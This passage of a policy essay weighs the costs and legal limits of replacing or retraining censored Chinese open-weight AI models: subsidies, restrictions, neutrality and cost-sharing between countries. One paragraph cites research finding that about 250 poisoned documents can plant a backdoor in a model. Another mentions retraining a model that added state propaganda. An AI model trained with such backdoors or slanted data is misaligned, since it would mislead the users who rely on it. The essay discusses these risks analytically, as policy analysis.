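| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | 32 billion | About 6 trillion tokens | $5 million |
| Apertus (September 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | $26 million |
| A model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold in several proposed laws | – | – | About $420 million |

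These figures leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run. The computing needed to clean a model of OLMo's size at Perplexity's scale costs less than $200. Replacement costs far more because a new model has to be taught everything, while cleaning only changes how an existing model handles a few subjects.

When Ai2 released OLMo 3, it reported that the model came close to the Qwen3 model of the same size with about a sixth of the training text. That was a considerable achievement on a small budget, but Alibaba has since released Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. The first Apertus was roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. It was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, so people whose languages commercial developers neglect could find it more useful than its overall performance suggests.

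A fully open model would satisfy some companies that reject Qwen, because their engineers could search the training data, but it would not give them certainty. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and so few would be hard to find among trillions of words. The published weights might also have been trained on something other than the published data. Checking this would require repeating the training, which would cost perhaps $5 million for OLMo and $26 million for Apertus, and random differences between runs would make the comparison inexact.

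#### Is there already a replacement?

American companies publish open-weight models without a public programme. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling, and Inkling did best in Nous's test of political answers. A deployer that cares mainly about censorship can therefore replace a Chinese model today.

Most deployers seem to care more about price and quality than about censorship. In October 2026 the three most popular models on the OpenRouter marketplace were all Chinese. The committees found that America lacked an open-weight model at the price and performance the market demands. Public money would therefore need to make an uncensored model cheaper or better, which costs far more than just producing one. Even if a government spent $260 million a year, most users might still use Qwen.

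*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes a way to get replacements without a large budget. American AI laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and on preventing the copying of their models. Under the proposal, this protection would go only to laboratories that release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions pass independent risk tests. Regular releases would help deployers plan, and competition between hosts should keep prices close to the cost of computing.

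This agreement would give the public access to models that private investors have already spent billions of dollars on. It could still harm the public if the laboratories used their legal protection to compete less. The laboratories would also choose which models to release, so the agreement would need to define "capable" strictly enough to stop them from releasing models nobody wanted. The proposal covers only weights, so companies that want to inspect the training data still couldn't.

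### Paying users to switch

The committees compare Chinese AI models to Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks. In 2012 a House committee warned that the equipment was a security threat, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid them to remove it under a programme known as "rip and replace".

The cost rose sharply. In September 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated that eligible carriers would need about $1.6 billion. That December Congress raised the size limit for eligible carriers from two million customers to ten million and provided $1.9 billion. Carriers then applied for about $5.6 billion, of which the FCC found roughly $5 billion reasonable. At first it could pay only about 40% of each carrier's approved costs, and some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts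 of their networks. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from the sale of radio spectrum.

The comparison holds best for how the problem arose. Small buyers chose the cheap product, the risk fell partly on other people, and the government acted only after the product had spread. The FCC's early estimate of the replacement cost was far too low, even though engineers could count the equipment. AI models are much harder to trace, so an estimate of the cost of replacing every Chinese model would be little better than a guess.

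Software is generally cheaper to replace than hardware, though. DoorDash, for example, expected to be able to drop most of its Chinese models quickly. Companies change models often, so many would stop using an old Qwen model without a subsidy. A government can also repair a model by retraining it, which is impossible with a Huawei radio. A host can then replace the censored model with the cleaned copy for all its customers at once.

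Paying everyone's full switching costs would therefore waste money. Each deployer in the example gains $10,000 from a clean copy and spends $12,000 to install it, so a payment of $2,500 would persuade it to switch. Paying all 500 deployers this amount would cost $1.25 million, compared with $6 million to reimburse them in full. Adding $3 million for the cleaning, the government would spend $4.25 million. Society would gain $15 million and spend $9 million on cleaning and installation, for a net gain of $6 million.

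But any payment for giving up a Chinese model rewards companies for having one. The FCC limited this by reimbursing only equipment that carriers had obtained by June 2020. A company that downloaded free weights has no invoice to prove when, and could install a model just to claim the money. The payments would be easier to control if they went to hosts, which have customer records, or to a short list of public services such as schools and hospitals. Hosts could also make the cleaned copy the default, so customers would switch without doing anything.

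### Three objections to spending the money

#### AI as state infrastructure

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, fears a larger public role. Stout quotes Ball as arguing in July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. If free models take away the revenue that pays for new ones, private investors leave and the state has to take over. Ball calls this "full AI communism", with governments supplying AI as "digital public infrastructure".

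Stout, who writes about technology and competition policy, replies that companies as well as the state can supply a public good. Open-source software is the usual example. The free Linux operating system copied many functions of Windows, and the profits moved to cloud computing, phones and applications. Free AI models are little threat to the best paid ones as long as customers keep paying for those, and Stout considers it ordinary competition if they stop.

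This is a stronger reply to Ball's prediction about investment than to the case for public funding. Companies built a huge industry on free software, but they also neglected OpenSSL until the Heartbleed scare, which shows that plentiful private supply can still leave maintenance undone.

Ball's warning also applies more to some of the four things a government could buy than to others. A testing body with $60 million a year would not make the state a supplier of AI, but a public laboratory with 10,000 chips that gave its models away would compete directly with Thinking Machines and other American companies, and could drive away their investors. OpenAI has its own reasons to worry about free competitors, though it signed an industry letter supporting open weights.

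#### Shared tools, and no early restrictions

That letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is dated 24 July 2026. The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models. They oppose "premature restrictions on open models". They do not mention China, although they published the letter a week after the launch of Kimi K3.

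Microsoft, Perplexity and Nous Research, which have all published cleaned Chinese models, signed it. They did not ask for money to clean more of them. The shared assets they want would still reduce the cost, because test questions, lists of censored topics and checked answers are the parts most likely to be reusable. Listing the topics and checking the answers accounted for up to $197,000 of the roughly $290,000 estimated earlier for one cleaning run. Public funding for those parts would leave the training to companies and would not favour any one model.

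The signatories also have an interest in this division of costs. Taxpayers would pay for the shared materials while hosts earned money from the models, and the letter does not commit any company to publish what it makes with those materials. A government could make publication a condition of access.

A university laboratory could also clean a model using the National AI Research Resource, a public program that gives researchers and students access to computing and data. The laboratory would still need money to pay staff. The House Science Committee voted in June 2026 to make the program permanent, according to Roll Call.

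#### Restrict the models instead

Others think a government should restrict Chinese models, which would cost taxpayers far less than replacing them. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at the Washington think tank FDD, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. If he is right, test results alone would change little.

An article in Just Security favours restrictions based on published tests. The Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban products from the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2024 and to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in 2025. It could use the same powers to stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models, or to limit the use of those models in particular industries. The article rejects an immediate general ban because nobody can recall weights that people have already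 downloaded, and because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

A restriction on hosts would be easier to enforce than one on files. Stout notes that the main American law on emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials", and that courts relied on this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A rule about commercial services would be more likely to survive in court, but it could push companies to download the original weights and run them privately, where no host would test or clean them.

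A restriction also costs deployers money. If all 500 deployers in the example had to change models, they would spend $6 million switching and might pay more each month for the replacement. These costs would not appear in the federal budget, so comparing only public spending would make restriction look cheaper than it is.

### Who decides what an uncensored answer is?

Retraining on carefully chosen answers can remove Beijing's account of Tiananmen from a model, but the experiment with 64,000 examples of Chinese state text showed that it can also add that account. A government that pays for cleaning therefore has to decide which answers count as clean.

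*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, accuses the sponsors of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act of "double standards" for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The complaint has some force when a government tests only its rivals' models for propaganda, although the newspaper is not a neutral judge of openness, since China's rules require political censorship. The simplest reply would be to ask American models the same questions and publish those results too.

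American officials also disagree with each other, and with their predecessors, about what neutrality means. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, citing diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. A later president could define neutrality differently. If the definition of a clean model changed with each administration, foreign users would have good reason to distrust any copy with an American government label.

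#### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits how the US government treats other people's speech much more than it limits the government's own speech. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that a Utah city could accept some monuments for its public park and refuse others, because the display was the city's own speech. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably publish its own cleaned model and choose how it answers. But an official model would be politically unattractive, because the law would allow the slant that users fear.

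Grants to private organisations are more complicated. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled that a public university that paid for student publications could not refuse to fund one because of its religious viewpoint. In 1998 it let a federal arts agency consider general standards of decency when choosing which artists to support. In 2013 it ruled that the government could not make organisations fighting AIDS adopt an official position on prostitution in return for funding. A cleaning contract could therefore probably specify the subjects, the languages and a standard of accuracy. A requirement that the company promote the government's foreign policy in its other models would be much harder to defend.

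Forcing every host to serve the government's version would be even harder to defend. In 2024 the Court said that a government may not interfere with private companies' speech to achieve its own idea of balance. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech, or whose speech they would be, so these cases offer guidance but may not be binding here.

#### Ways to limit political control

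Some parts of cleaning involve less political judgement than others. Restoring answers that a model refused to give does not require an official view of the subject. Correcting a factual claim requires evidence, such as the dated sources that Nous attached to each of its test questions. Choosing how to describe a disputed territory is a political decision, though a cleaned model could present the main positions and who holds them. A contract could cover the first two kinds of work and leave the third to the modifier, although choosing which facts to include would still involve judgement.

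The choice of topics also matters. Just Security reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states, which an American list of censored Chinese topics might have left out. Reviewers from several countries would catch more omissions, and their disagreements would show which answers need more than one account.

An independent board could keep the government that funds the cleaning from dictating the models' answers, as with public broadcasting. American law requires the government to respect the professional independence of the Voice of America, which it funds to broadcast abroad. That law did not stop the administration from putting almost all of the broadcaster's staff on leave in March 2025, and much of its output stopped. A cleaning programme would be somewhat harder to undo, because the models it had already published would remain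 available. If it also published every question, answer and source, anyone who objected could change the disputed part and release another version.

### Which countries should pay?

If one country pays to clean a model, everyone else can use it for free. Each country is therefore tempted, like the 500 deployers, to let others pay, and there is no world government to tax them.

When cleaning is cheap, it may not matter much that some countries benefit without paying. Suppose cleaning a model costs $3 million and produces $15 million in benefits, 40% of which go to people and companies in the United States. The country would gain $6 million, so the American government should pay even if nobody else does. A country that receives 10% of the benefits would gain only $1.5 million and would not do the work alone. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in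 NATO, where the largest member had the most reason to pay and smaller ones tended to contribute less than their share. The arrangement may be unfair, but a $3 million job does not justify years of negotiation over how to split the bill.

Testing is easier to divide because governments can share the work itself. The United States and nine other governments already exchange methods for measuring and evaluating AI through an international network. Just Security suggests turning this exchange into regular joint assessments that also include governments outside the network, such as those of Taiwan and Poland. Joint results would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism. Ten governments contributing $6 million each a year would match the $60 million proposed for CAISI.

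Governments could divide the remaining cost partly by language. All users benefit from the engineering and from tests of a model's security, so the larger economies could pay for these together. Each government could pay for questions, answers and checking in its own language. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking far more censored in Chinese than in Spanish, so Taiwan has much more to gain from Chinese-language cleaning than Spain has from a Spanish version. That gives Taiwan a reason to pay for it whatever other governments do.

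Replacement is expensive enough to need a formal agreement. One precedent is the 2009 vaccine commitment, in which Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million and Canada $200 million towards a product mainly for other countries. In AI, the European Union is paying more than half of the €37.4 million budget of OpenEuroLLM, a project by about 20 companies, universities and computing centres to build open models for European languages. An alliance could use a similar arrangement to pay for a laboratory on the scale the ATOM Project wants. If ten governments split its annual computing bill of $260 million equally, each would pay $26 million, though they would first have to agree where to put the chips and who would choose the training data.

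Countries could also contribute in proportion to national income, roughly as they do at the United Nations. But China pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget, and it will not pay that share of the cost of removing its own censorship. Poorer countries, where a Chinese model may be the only affordable one, could reasonably pay nothing. Their use of a cleaned copy adds almost nothing to its cost, so charging them would only lead some of them to keep using the original model.
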